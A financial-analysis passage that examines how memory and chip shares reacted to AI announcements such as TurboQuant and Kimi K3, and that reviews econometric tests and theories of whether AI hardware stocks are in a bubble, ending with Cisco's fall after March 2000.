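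Memory investors had either missed the paper or thought it unimportant. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in the year to 26 March 2026, according to Trading Economics' *Micron Technology Stock Price Hits 9-week Low* (2026), and the paper was public for most of that year. The announcement did contain some news, because Google was now promoting the method, which made Google more likely to use it, and a leading machine-learning conference had accepted the paper. Even so, the episode is more like EntreMed's jump after a front-page story about published research than the DeepSeek fall, which followed news of a new app's popularity that investors could not have known a few days before.

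### The fall, day by day

The table shows changes in closing prices, except for Micron's on 25 March, which is a change during trading reported in Benzinga's *Memory Stocks Slide As Google's New AI Efficiency Breakthrough* (2026). The KOSPI is the main Korean share index.

| Session | Micron | SK Hynix | Samsung | KOSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 March | about −3.5% | +1.0% | +0.1% | +1.6% |
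| Thursday 26 March | −7.0% | −6.2% | −4.7% | −3.2% |
| Friday 27 and Monday 30 March together | −9.5% | −6.4% | −2.1% | −3.4% |
| Close of 25 March to close of 30 March | −15.8% | −12.3% | −6.7% | −6.5% |

Sandisk makes flash memory, which keeps files when the power is off. Its shares fell about 3 per cent during Wednesday's trading and, according to Webull, 11 per cent on Thursday.

Reports disagree about when the fall began. Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell* describes Thursday as the second day of decline on both continents, but in Seoul it was the first. Both Korean memory makers rose slightly on Wednesday, before New York opened (Financial News, *KOSPI Closes Up 1.59% at 5,642 on Institutional Buying*, 2026). They fell the next day, after Micron and Sandisk had fallen in America (Kim, *Foreign investors dump about 3 trillion won; KOSPI tumbles 3%*, 2026).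 Oninvest's American figures for Thursday, 7.2 per cent for Micron and 10.1 per cent for Sandisk, were also taken mid-session.

According to DigitalToday, Samsung's shares fell 0.2 per cent on Friday and SK Hynix's fell 1.2 per cent, in a market that had opened almost 3 per cent down. On Monday Samsung lost 1.9 per cent and SK Hynix 5.3 per cent, which Oh, a reporter at the same outlet, attributed to the war involving Iran. On Tuesday 31 March they fell by a further 5.2 and 7.6 per cent respectively.

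Investors had several other reasons to sell that week, including the war. On Thursday the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell 2.4 per cent. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, March 26* (2026) lists rising oil prices, tension over Iran and a court ruling against Meta and Alphabet. Foreign investors had been selling Korean shares every day since 19 March, five days before Google's announcement, according to Financial News' *Foreign Investors Sell for 9 Straight Days Amid Middle East Tensions* (2026).

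Micron's shares had also started falling before the TurboQuant news. On 18 March the company reported record profits and a steep rise in planned investment, which made investors worry about a future glut (*Micron moves lower after earnings* (2026) covers the next morning's trading). The shares fell 30 per cent, from $461.74 that day to $321.80 on 30 March, and more than two-fifths of that loss came before the TurboQuant news.

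Micron's 7 per cent fall on Thursday was ordinary for such a volatile share after adjusting for the market's fall. The S&P 500 lost 1.7 per cent, so if Micron normally moves twice as far as the market, its abnormal return was about −3.5 per cent. On 23 June Micron fell 13 per cent without comparable news about efficiency, as Morningstar's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff* reports, and both Korean memory makers fell more than 12 per cent.

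### The wrong firms fell furthest

On 26 March, shares in flash and hard-disk makers fell more than shares in the makers of high-bandwidth memory, where most of a model's cache sits. The flash maker Sandisk lost 11 per cent, and the disk makers Seagate and Western Digital lost 8.3 and 7.7 per cent, according to News Quantified. Micron lost 7.0 per cent, SK Hynix 6.2 and Samsung 4.7. If investors had sold in proportion to the damage to each firm, the order would have been nearly the reverse, with the three memory makers falling most, flash makers less and disk makers hardly at all.

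Storage makers have some exposure, because operators can move idle caches to flash drives and Google's announcement also covers compressing the large indexes behind search engines. But neither seems likely to matter more to a disk maker than the cache itself matters to SK Hynix.

Profit-taking explains the pattern better. Shares in Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, had risen 700 per cent since the end of August, according to Schussler. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot said in Oninvest's report that investors had already been looking for a reason to sell. This explanation fits only loosely, since Kioxia lost only about 6 per cent on Thursday. Different trading hours also make it harder to compare price moves in Tokyo, Seoul and New York.

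Nvidia should have held steady or gained, because its accelerators could serve more users with the same memory. On Friday 27 March it fell 2.2 per cent to $167.46, according to *Stock Market Today, March 27* (2026), while the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.9 per cent. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so this was a slightly smaller fall than the index's drop would imply.

Most analysts told clients not to worry, and many cited the Jevons paradox. That argument is weak for a method that saves only memory, because memory makers in the earlier example gained only if the elasticity exceeded five. Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors gave a better reason for calm when he argued that the method would make little difference to demand because shortages were extreme. But anything that eased the shortage could still bring memory prices down.

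Suppose, with invented numbers, that caches filled 40 per cent of high-bandwidth memory and that this memory made up a quarter of Micron's sales. If every operator cut its cache sixfold and left the freed memory unused, Micron would lose about 8 per cent of its sales. If operators already stored the cache in 4 bits and moved to 3 bits, it would lose 2.5 per cent. Micron's shares fell about 19 per cent over the four sessions after the announcement. To justify the whole fall by TurboQuant, an investor would have to assume that the lost orders also ended the shortage and lowered memory prices.

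### Micron from $322 to $1,214 and back to $913

Monday 30 March was the low point for Micron.

| Date in 2026 | Micron share price |
|---|---|
| 18 March, before its results | $461.74 |
| 30 March | $321.80 |
| 1 April | $367.85 |
| 22 April | $471.64 |
| May, after a 15 per cent rise in one day | $746.81 |
| 25 June | $1,213.56 |
| 26 October | $912.84 |

Micron's shares began to recover on 31 March, when they rose 5 per cent. They rose another 8.9 per cent on 1 April, when Financial News (2026) cited hopes of peace and a growing view that fears about TurboQuant had gone too far. Sandisk and Western Digital rose too. By 22 April Micron was trading above its price before the March results, having recovered the whole 30 per cent fall in a little over three weeks.

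An overreaction should reverse quickly and completely, as this fall did, so the case for overreaction is stronger here than for DeepSeek, where Nvidia's first rebound disappeared within a week. But the reversal erased the effects of every cause of the fall together, including the war and the worry about Micron's spending plans, and those effects cannot be separated using the price alone.

The rise after April is weaker evidence than it looks. Reversing the fall that followed Google's announcement would have taken the shares back to about $396. They reached three times that by 25 June, so most of the gain must have had other causes, mainly profit. *Micron surges after earnings* (2026) reports that Micron's June results were far above forecasts because both working memory and flash were scarce and expensive. On the same day, Sandisk's shares rose 22 per cent, while Apple's fell 6.1 per cent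 after it raised iPad and MacBook prices to cover memory costs, according to CommBank's *Wall St split as slide in big tech hits Nasdaq* (2026).

Those results show that anyone who sold in March because they expected compression to soon leave memory makers with unsold chips was wrong about the next quarter. They do not show whether TurboQuant reduced demand at all, because factories would stay full whether the shortage was 30 per cent or 20 per cent, and operators take time to adopt a new method. Samsung's forecast on 7 April of an eightfold rise in quarterly profit (Business Recorder, 2026) is not evidence either way, since nearly all of that quarter came before TurboQuant was announced.

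Micron's share price in October was still 2.8 times its March low, though 25 per cent below its June close. It was only about 12 times the company's profit per share over the previous year, which *Micron Technology Inc (MU)* gives as $75.39. For a memory maker, such a low multiple can mean that investors expect profits to fall, and the causes of such a fall, chiefly new factories, have little to do with compression. An investor who bought on 30 March did very well, but largely because memory was in short supply.

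### Kimi K3 and its price

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights. The model had 2.8 trillion weights, against 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1, and ranked third in the world on a composite test of ability run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Taboga compared the cost of using K3 with the cost of using its rivals.

R1's output had been priced at about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's reasoning model. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and more than twice that of Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model from xAI. K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to do the same work. Running the whole set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29 per cent less than with Sol but 3.8 times as much as with Grok. K3 was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

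K3's high price does not prove that it needed a lot of computing power, because the price includes Moonshot's margin. But Moonshot did not claim that training was unusually cheap, and within days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all. If anything, a developer's shortage of computing power is good for the firms that sell it.

Taboga measured price changes from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

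| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers that mainly sell AI models | Zhipu AI −35.1%, MiniMax −17.1% |
| Diversified Chinese technology companies | Tencent −1.3%, Alibaba −0.7%, Xiaomi +3.9% |
| Chips | World semiconductor index −6.7%, SOX −5.8%, Nvidia −4.6% |
| Large US technology companies | Alphabet −6.5%, Meta −5.2%, Amazon −3.0%, Microsoft −0.5% |
| Broad US indices | Nasdaq 100 −3.1%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

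The two broad US indices fell almost exactly as far as they had in the DeepSeek window, but Nvidia fell only about a quarter as far as it had then. If we again assume that Nvidia moves twice as far as the market, its abnormal return over the two days was about −1.6 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Taboga interprets this as a response to news of a new supplier. Before K3, Zhipu had the best open model and MiniMax had the only open model that could process images and video. K3 competed directly with both. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they earn their money from other businesses. The explanation is plausible, though a loss of a third in two days is large for one new competitor. Moonshot was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its yearly revenue, so some investors may have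 sold Zhipu shares to free up money for Moonshot.

This explanation does not account for the 5.8 per cent fall in the SOX, because a rival that needs similar hardware gives investors no reason to sell chip makers' shares. Taboga lists three other events in those days: company results, a repricing of semiconductor shares that was already under way, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He therefore presents his figures as descriptive and does not claim that K3 caused the price changes.

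Chip shares were already falling before K3's release. On 15 July Sandisk fell more than 12 per cent and SK Hynix 8 per cent in early US trading (Wallstreetcn, *Sandisk Plunges Over 12% to Lead Decline, SK Hynix Drops 8%*, 2026). The next day TSMC raised its investment plans. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) attributed that Friday's falls to TSMC's plans, profit-taking and the prospect of higher interest rates, and did not mention K3. By then an exchange-traded fund of the 25 largest US-listed chip companies had lost 9.5 per cent in a month. A TechTimes headline that Taboga cites nevertheless attributed a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks to K3.

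### Did investors learn to tell the news apart?

| | DeepSeek R1 | TurboQuant | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of news | A strong model trained and run with little computing | Less memory needed while a model answers | A new rival at near-frontier prices |
| Firms hit hardest | Power producers Vistra (−28%) and Constellation (−21%), Nvidia (−17%) | Sandisk (−11%), Seagate (−8%), Western Digital (−8%) on 26 March | Zhipu (−35%), MiniMax (−17%) |
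| Speed | A week after the release, a month after the training cost was public | One to two days after the announcement, eleven months after the paper | Within a day or two |
| Other news at the time | Company results, and a rally in AI shares days before | Iran war, Micron's investment plans | Iran war, TSMC's investment plans, company results |
| Later path | Nvidia up 58% after a year, then lost more than half of that gain | Micron recovered fully by 22 April and more than tripled by late June | Nvidia about 30% lower by late November, after much other bad news |

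The last column supports the view that investors had learned. In January 2025 they sold Nvidia on news of a cheap Chinese model, and in July 2026 they mostly sold the direct competitors of an expensive one. But investors separated winners from losers in January 2025 too, when Meta and Apple rose while chip makers fell, so they may have been equally skilled both times and reacted differently because the news was different.

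If investors had learned from earlier episodes, they would have reacted better to the same kind of news. Each of the three episodes brought a different kind of news, so the effect of experience cannot be separated from the effect of the news itself. The two most similar were DeepSeek and TurboQuant, which both concerned needing less hardware, and the reaction to TurboQuant was less well targeted. It was largest for firms that the method barely affects, and it followed a paper that had been public for much longer than DeepSeek's.

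These three cases are a biased sample because they are famous for the price falls that followed. A count of investors' mistakes and successes would also have to include releases after which prices did not react, such as DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and the TurboQuant paper in April 2025. A fair test would have engineers sort several dozen releases by the hardware they save, without seeing share prices, and then compare each firm's abnormal return with its exposure. Three cases are too few to show that investors learned anything, and K3 is especially weak evidence because chip shares were already falling when Moonshot released it.

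## Is there a bubble in AI hardware stocks?

Chip shares fell from high prices after DeepSeek, TurboQuant and Kimi K3. Whether they fell too far depends partly on whether those prices were too high. Economists have found bubble-like price rises in Nvidia, TSMC and Micron. When US industries have risen as much as chip stocks overall had by the end of 2025, about half have crashed within two years. Neither finding shows that the shares were overpriced, because fast-growing profits can cause the same price rises.

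### What counts as a bubble

A bubble is the part of a price that expected payments to owners cannot justify at any reasonable discount rate. Wang and Chen write the price as a fundamental value plus a bubble component, so anyone who claims there is a bubble needs an estimate of the fundamental value. In the week Nvidia's shares fell on news about DeepSeek, Damodaran's estimate implied a large bubble in the shares, while Morningstar's implied none.

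A high price alone is weak evidence of a bubble. Nvidia's shares traded at 90 times its past profit in February 2023 and turned out to be cheap. A later crash doesn't prove a bubble either, because a fairly priced share also falls when the outcome investors hoped for doesn't happen. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) avoids having to judge whether prices were justified by defining a bubble as a boom followed by a crash that wipes out the gain. Bubbles are easy to count under this definition, but nobody can recognise one until it is over, and the count includes booms in which investors had good reasons for their hopes.

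Fama set a stricter test in his Nobel lecture, where he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, the price was wrong if investors could have used public information to predict the fall. Fama doubts that anyone has found a reliable way to make such predictions. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tests this claim. It also describes past warnings, including Robert Shiller's in December 1996 that US share prices were high, after which prices doubled before they fell.

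A bubble can exist even when no buyer is making a mistake. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and a price of $150, and investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. They will hold it only if they expect the extra $50 to grow, on average, to $55 next year. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the bubble bursts and the extra vanishes, the extra must grow to $68.75 if the bubble survives, a rise of 37.5 per cent. Buyers who know all this can still be willing to pay $150. Economists call this a rational bubble, though Greenwood and colleagues note that recent evidence has gone against the theory.

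### Testing for explosive prices

A component that must grow by 37.5 per cent a year soon dominates the price, which then accelerates away from profits. Economists look for this acceleration with a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data:

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + effects of recent price changes + surprise

If the coefficient δ is one and μ is zero, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is roughly today's price, as in a random walk. If δ is below one, the price tends to return to some level. If δ is above one, the price is explosive, because each rise makes the next expected rise larger. With δ at 1.005 and μ at zero, the expected price doubles in about 139 trading days.

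A researcher dates a bubble by estimating δ on an early stretch of data, then estimating it again after adding each later day. The bubble starts when the estimate is far enough above one and ends when it drops back.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a version of this test that allows volatility to change over time to twelve large technology and chip companies. The standard version assumes constant volatility, so it can misclassify a turbulent period as a bubble. For 2022 to 2026, the standard version classed eleven of the twelve shares as explosive, and the adjusted version classed six: Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Broadcom, Alphabet and the software company Palantir.

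They date Nvidia's explosive period from November 2023 to September 2024, although their introduction gives January to August 2024. TSMC's began in September 2025 and Micron's in October 2025, and both were still running when the data ended in 2026. They found no explosive period in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. Their method dates the start of the dotcom bubble in the Nasdaq to April 1995. An investor who sold then would have missed five years of gains, and even at its 2002 low the index was higher than it had been in April 1995.

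Nvidia's price did not crash when its explosive period ended. The shares cost about $106 in September 2024 and, by Sarkar and Wells's own figures, $147 in November. Even after the steep fall of November 2026, they cost 38 per cent more than in September 2024. In these tests, "collapse" means only that the estimate of δ has dropped below a threshold, which can happen while the price is still rising, but more slowly than before.

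The thresholds make this likely. Sarkar and Wells's method gives each share a score, which is the number of days multiplied by (δ − 1). A bubble starts when the score exceeds a tenth of the logarithm of the number of days, and it ends when the score falls below half of that logarithm. With 500 days of data, the thresholds are 0.62 and 3.11, so a share that scores 2 meets the conditions for both the start and the end of a bubble. The method also allows only one bubble per share, so it could not have dated a second one in Nvidia after 2024.

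In simulations, Sarkar and Wells detected the start of a bubble between 64 and 98 per cent of the time, depending mostly on how early in the data it began. Because they had programmed the bubbles as explosive prices, the simulations measure how well the method finds explosive prices, not how often such prices are too high.

Their estimates for the whole period from 2022 to 2026 give weaker evidence of a bubble than the dates do. The estimate of δ is above one for every company except Tesla, but only Micron's margin of error excludes one.

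### Three answers for the Nasdaq

Basele, Phillips and Shi found more bubbles. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025) uses a test that tries many start and end dates, so it can find several bubbles in one series. In data from December 2022 to January 2025, they report bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all of the "Magnificent Seven" (the seven largest US technology companies of the time) except Apple. Their later paper, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), also finds clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few shares such as Nvidia.

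Even studies that use the same test disagree about whether the Nasdaq was in a bubble. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, applied the test used by Basele and colleagues to monthly, inflation-adjusted Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025. They found only one explosive period, from November 1999 to March 2000. Basele and colleagues' data started in 2017, so they could compare the AI boom mostly with an earlier boom in the same shares. If the result can depend on when the sample starts, the test is weak evidence that the Nasdaq was in a bubble.

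All three teams find something unusual in Nvidia's share price. They disagree less about individual chip makers than about the market as a whole, so the more important question is how to interpret explosive behaviour in a chip maker's share price.

### Why fast profit growth looks like a bubble

These tests use share prices but not earnings. If a company's profits double every year and investors always pay 20 times profits, the share price also doubles, and a test may report a bubble even though the multiple never changed. Applied to a price in dollars with 500 days of data, Sarkar and Wells's starting rule would flag any share that rose smoothly by about 37 per cent a year. Testing the logarithm of the price solves this for steady growth, because the logarithm then rises in a straight line, but the problem remains when growth speeds up.

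This objection applies well to Nvidia. Its share price roughly doubled between November 2023 and September 2024, and its quarterly profit per share also roughly doubled between the results reported in November 2023 and November 2024. Sarkar and Wells present the match between their dates and Nvidia's earnings news as support for their method, since the period began with a surprisingly good report and ended when forecasts stopped rising so quickly. But the match could also mean that the test is detecting growth in earnings rather than a bubble. The reasons they give for the rise in Micron's and TSMC's shares also concern profits, since high-bandwidth memory is scarce and TSMC dominates advanced chip production.

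To measure how serious the problem is, Chen and colleagues added to the Campbell-Shiller formula a new technology that speeds up dividend growth for a time and then fades. As the years of fast growth approach, investors discount them less, so the price rises relative to dividends. The ratio falls back once dividends catch up. The resulting price path looks like a bubble and its collapse, even though investors in the model make no mistakes.

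The standard test falsely detected a bubble in 93 per cent of samples simulated from this model when applied to prices, and in all samples when applied to the ratio of price to dividends. With a 5 per cent error rate, it should have done so in about one sample in twenty.

Chen and colleagues estimated how Nasdaq prices moved with technology investment, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019, then used that relationship to predict prices from 2020 to 2025. They tested the unpredicted part of the price for explosive growth and found none, but explosive growth did remain for December 1999 to March 2000. They repeated the test for seven individual companies, using revenue and research spending per share to predict prices. Nvidia showed the strongest sign of explosive growth before this adjustment and none after it, while Tesla still showed one.

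The adjustment can also hide a bubble. In the fitted relationship, a 1 per cent increase in technology investment is associated with a Nasdaq about 2.1 per cent higher. The estimate of fundamental value therefore rises when hyperscalers spend more on data centres, whether or not that spending will be profitable. Between 2020 and 2025 the Nasdaq was on average 17 per cent below the estimate, which is hard to take as a sign that shares were cheap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can raise the investment figures, so their result doesn't rule out speculation. They also found that the fitted relationship had not been stable.

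The difficulty is even greater for Nvidia, because Chen and colleagues subtract Nvidia's own revenue. Their result is good evidence that Nvidia's share price did not run ahead of its sales, but not evidence against an "earnings bubble", in which the sales themselves are temporary.

### What followed earlier run-ups

Greenwood and colleagues counted how often US industries crashed after large price rises, without modelling fundamental value. Between 1928 and 2012 they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over that time, and gained at least 50 per cent over five years. In 21 of the 40 cases the industry then crashed, meaning that prices dropped by 40 per cent or more from any point in the next two years. Across all industries and dates, the chance of such a crash in any two years was 14 per cent.

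Raising or lowering the required rise changes the odds a great deal:

| Required rise over two years | Number of cases | Crashed within two years | Average return relative to the market over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

In the row for 100 per cent, the industries that crashed lost 42 per cent on average over the two years, and the other 19 gained 46 per cent, so the average return was zero. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise does not predict unusually low returns. But investors could have earned about 10 per cent on government bills over the same periods with far less risk. This suggests that prices may have been too high, although with so few cases the shortfall could be due to chance.

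Investors who recognised a boom early did not necessarily profit from betting against it. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30 per cent over about six months before the peak. In computer hardware, which qualified as a boom in March 1999, they rose another 113 per cent over 17 months.

The 40 cases are also not independent. Three of the crashes were in industries that qualified in 1929, and five were in industries that qualified in 1999 or 2000. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on 107 cases from other countries and got almost the same result, with 53 crashes, but many of those came from the same worldwide booms.

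Goetzmann and colleagues extended the US data to 2024 and added older records for 1871 to 1938. They also found that prices changed little on average after a boom. Greenwood and colleagues found that a further large gain became no more likely after a run-up, but Goetzmann and colleagues found that after an industry's share prices had doubled in a year, both a crash and another boom were more likely than usual. Goetzmann and colleagues defined a boom differently and tracked prices for a shorter period afterwards. If they are right, a boom is mainly a sign of a wide range of possible outcomes, which can be consistent with an efficient price.

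Fama's test also allows investors to use information other than the price. Greenwood and colleagues found that booms that crashed more often had rising volatility, many firms issuing new shares, young firms outperforming old ones, and a price that rose abruptly instead of steadily. Several of these signs also predicted low average returns, which is evidence against efficient pricing. The researchers corrected for having tested many signs. Sales growth did not distinguish the US booms that crashed from those that did not. This record therefore gives little support to investors who point to Nvidia's revenue as protection against a crash, though sales are not profits and the sample is small.

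### Chip stocks against that record

In December 2025 the investment research firm Ned Davis Research calculated that US semiconductor shares met all three conditions. Bloomberg (2025) reported that seven chip companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, also met them individually. The individual results are weaker evidence, because Greenwood and colleagues did not study single shares, which double far more often than whole industries. The Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* reported that chip shares had risen 470 per cent in five years, compared with more than 900 per cent in the five years to March 2000.

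Based on the historical record, chip stocks then have about a 53 per cent chance of crashing by the end of 2027. If they had qualified some months before the strategists' note, part of the two years had already passed when the note was published. The only comparable episode in the US list is that of the electronic equipment industry, which includes chip makers and qualified in December 1999. Its shares rose another 31 per cent in three months and then fell 75 per cent.

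The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which differs somewhat from the Ned Davis group, closed 2025 at 7,083. By its close on 6 October 2026 it had risen another 87 per cent, to 13,218 (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026). That is nearly three times the average further rise before a crash in the US record, and the speed of the rise matches one of the warning signs. On 2 December the index closed at 9,627, 27 per cent below its October close (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). It passed 10,000 the next day, then fell 6.4 per cent on 4 December (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

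By early December the index had not fallen to about 7,931, which would be 40 per cent below its October close, so chip stocks had not crashed by this measure. Even at that level, the index would be 12 per cent higher than at the end of 2025. An investor who bought when the strategists published their warning could therefore still be ahead after such a crash. The crash alone would not show that the price in December 2025 had been too high, though it would be better evidence about the price in October 2026.

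### Uncertainty about a new technology

Share prices can also boom and crash when every investor reasons well. The finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed two versions of this argument. One, in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), starts from the fact that uncertainty about a company's growth rate makes its shares more valuable, because growth compounds.

Suppose a firm's profits will grow for ten years at either 5 or 25 per cent a year, with equal probability. Profits would reach 1.6 times today's level at 5 per cent and 9.3 times at 25 per cent, an average of 5.5 times. The profits of a firm certain to grow at 15 per cent, the average of the two rates, would reach only 4.0 times today's level. If investors value both firms on expected profit in ten years and require the same return, the uncertain firm is worth 35 per cent more. If they then learn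 that its growth will be 5 per cent, its shares lose 70 per cent of their value, although the earlier price was fair. The shares lose 26 per cent even if investors learn that growth will be 15 per cent, because the uncertainty has gone.

Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's prices at their peak in 2000. They found that amount plausible because it would also explain the high volatility of Nasdaq shares.

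*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds a reason for prices to fall even when the technology succeeds. While few companies use a new technology, investors can diversify away the risk that it fails. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can no longer do so, because failure would hurt all companies at once. Investors then require a higher return, and prices drop. Pástor and Veronesi expect the effect to be strongest for technologies that are very uncertain and spread fast, a description that fits AI. In hindsight, the rise and fall in prices looks like a bubble because people study the technologies that ended up spreading, but nobody could have predicted the fall.

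This account predicts that AI shares become more sensitive to the health of the whole economy before they fall. But a bubble would produce some of the same evidence, because AI hardware firms now move the market index used to measure that sensitivity (β).

Share issues aren't conclusive evidence of a bubble either. Greenwood and colleagues found them to be a warning sign, but Pástor and Veronesi argue that companies may rationally list when their prospects improve. The best-known listing plans of 2026, such as Anthropic's, also come from AI developers, not chip makers.

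### Overvaluation that leaves something behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, accepts that AI shares may be overpriced but argues that this could permanently change the economy. In his model, investment in AI adds productive capacity and moves income towards the people who own it. Owners save a larger part of their income as they grow richer, and their savings can pay for a permanently larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle in one of two long-run states, with either little capital or a lot.

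When shares are priced correctly, the economy stays at a low level of capital because no investor gains by investing first. Temporary optimism can move it out of that state by raising share prices and the demand for investment, which also raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). If the optimism ends before capital passes a threshold, the economy returns to its low level of capital. If it lasts beyond that point, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and investors have sound reasons to maintain it. Workers then earn higher wages, and real interest rates end up lower.

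AI chips last only a few years, so in this account the lasting change is the saving that pays to replace them, not the chips that hyperscalers buy during the boom. Hardware firms could then keep selling a great deal after a crash, but the economy's gains alone would not make up the losses of shareholders who bought near the top.

The accounts differ in what they predict:

| Account | Are the shares overpriced in the boom? | What should happen |
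|---|---|---|
| Mispricing | Yes | Public information predicts low returns, and profits fall short of forecasts on average |
| Uncertain growth (Pástor and Veronesi, 2006) | No | Shares are unusually volatile, and prices relative to profits fall as forecasting gets easier |
| Spreading technology (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) | No | AI shares become more exposed to the whole economy, investors require higher returns, and nobody can predict the fall |
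| Lasting shift to more capital (Caballero) | Yes, for a time | Real interest rates rise in the boom. After a late correction, share prices fall but investment and wages stay high |

Predictable errors distinguish the explanation in the first row from the two below it. Market-wide evidence that high long-term profit forecasts precede low returns favours mispricing. So do the warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues identified, except for rising volatility, which uncertainty also predicts. None of this evidence is specific to AI hardware, and the five-year outcomes that would test the 2026 forecasts won't be known until 2031. Caballero's account will also take years to test, because it looks the same as ordinary mispricing during the boom.

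### A verdict for each layer

Some parts of the AI industry may be in a bubble while others are not. Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers and examine what supports prices in each layer and what could make them too high.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could make them too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Actual sales, high margins, scarce supply | Treating a shortage as permanent, few customers, customers' own chips |
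| Cloud companies | Existing customers, strong finances | Spending to defend a position and earning little on it |
| Data centres and power | Physical limits on supply | Loans that last longer than the equipment stays useful |
| AI model developers | Very fast growth in use | High computing costs, interchangeable products, terms of funding that outsiders cannot see |
| Applications | Products built into customers' work | Customers can switch easily |

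They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in privately owned model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the leading chip companies better supported because these already generate cash flow. They also propose a four-step scale for each layer, from "buildout" (heavy investment with plausible support) to "fragile bubble".

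Wang and Chen acknowledge that they made no new measurements. They describe how a researcher could combine valuations, explosive-price tests, measures of hype and calculations of whether data centres pay for themselves, but they don't apply the scale to any layer with numbers. Most of their evidence supports either side. Large revenue growth may confirm demand or reflect duplicate orders, and heavy spending may be necessary or wasteful. A conclusion that some parts of AI are in a bubble and others aren't is hard to refute unless someone states beforehand which price or sales figures would count against it.

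Wang and Chen's ranking of the layers is also a hypothesis. Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices more often among chip and infrastructure companies than among the large technology companies that buy from them, the reverse of what the ranking suggests. Chen and colleagues' result for Nvidia supports the ranking, because the bubble signal disappeared after they adjusted for revenue. These tests cannot cover most model developers, whose shares have no daily market price, so the most important comparison for the ranking is missing.

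The largest weakness of judging each layer separately is that companies in one layer buy from companies in another. If investors valued Anthropic too highly, some of the money they gave it still reaches Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers as ordinary revenue, which Wang and Chen's table then counts as support for chip makers' share prices. A chip maker can therefore be fairly priced for the orders it has, while those orders depend on investors overpaying for its customers. Wang and Chen recognise this risk and suggest tracing the links between suppliers and customers, but their verdicts for each layer do not account for it. Damodaran's big market delusion, in which rivals' share prices cannot all be right, creates a similar problem within a layer.

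## Why do chip stocks fall while earnings are rising?

A chip maker's existing orders determine its profits for the next year or so, but most of its value comes from profits in later years. Its shares can therefore fall even when it reports record results, either because investors now expect lower profits in those later years or because they require a higher return.

Suppose a firm will pay its owners $10 billion next year, $15 billion the year after and $20 billion in the third year, with growth of 4 per cent a year from then on. At a discount rate of 9 per cent it is worth $358 billion, and the first three payments make up only a tenth of that. Suppose investors then learn that payments will drop to $15 billion in the fourth year and grow by 4 per cent a year after that. Payments will still double between the first year and the third, but the firm's value falls by 25 per cent, to $269 billion.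 The value would also fall by 25 per cent if the forecasts stayed the same and investors required a return of 10.6 per cent instead of 9. Neither change affects the profits the firm reports during those three years.

### Cisco after March 2000

In the dotcom crash, shares in the network-equipment maker Cisco fell while its revenue was still rising. They closed at a record $80.06 on 27 March 2000, about 140 times forecast profit. Quarterly revenue kept growing, from about $4.4 billion in the quarter to January 2000 to $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001, but by then the shares had lost more than half their value. Revenue dropped 30 per cent in the following quarter because many of the young telecoms companies that bought Cisco's equipment had run out of money. Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory it could not sell, and in October 2002 its shares traded below $9.

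For most of a year, Cisco's share price was a better guide to its future than its sales were. The company later recovered. Yearly revenue tripled from $18.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $56.7 billion in fiscal 2025, and profit per share rose about sevenfold, from $0.36 to $2.55, but the share price did not pass its March 2000 record until December 2025.

Cisco's high price-to-earnings multiple explains the delay. An investor who paid $80 a share in 2000, wanted a return of 9 per cent a year for ten years and expected to sell at an ordinary 20 times earnings needed Cisco to earn about $9.50 a share by 2010. That required earnings to grow by 32 per cent a year, but Cisco earned $1.33 a share in 2010.

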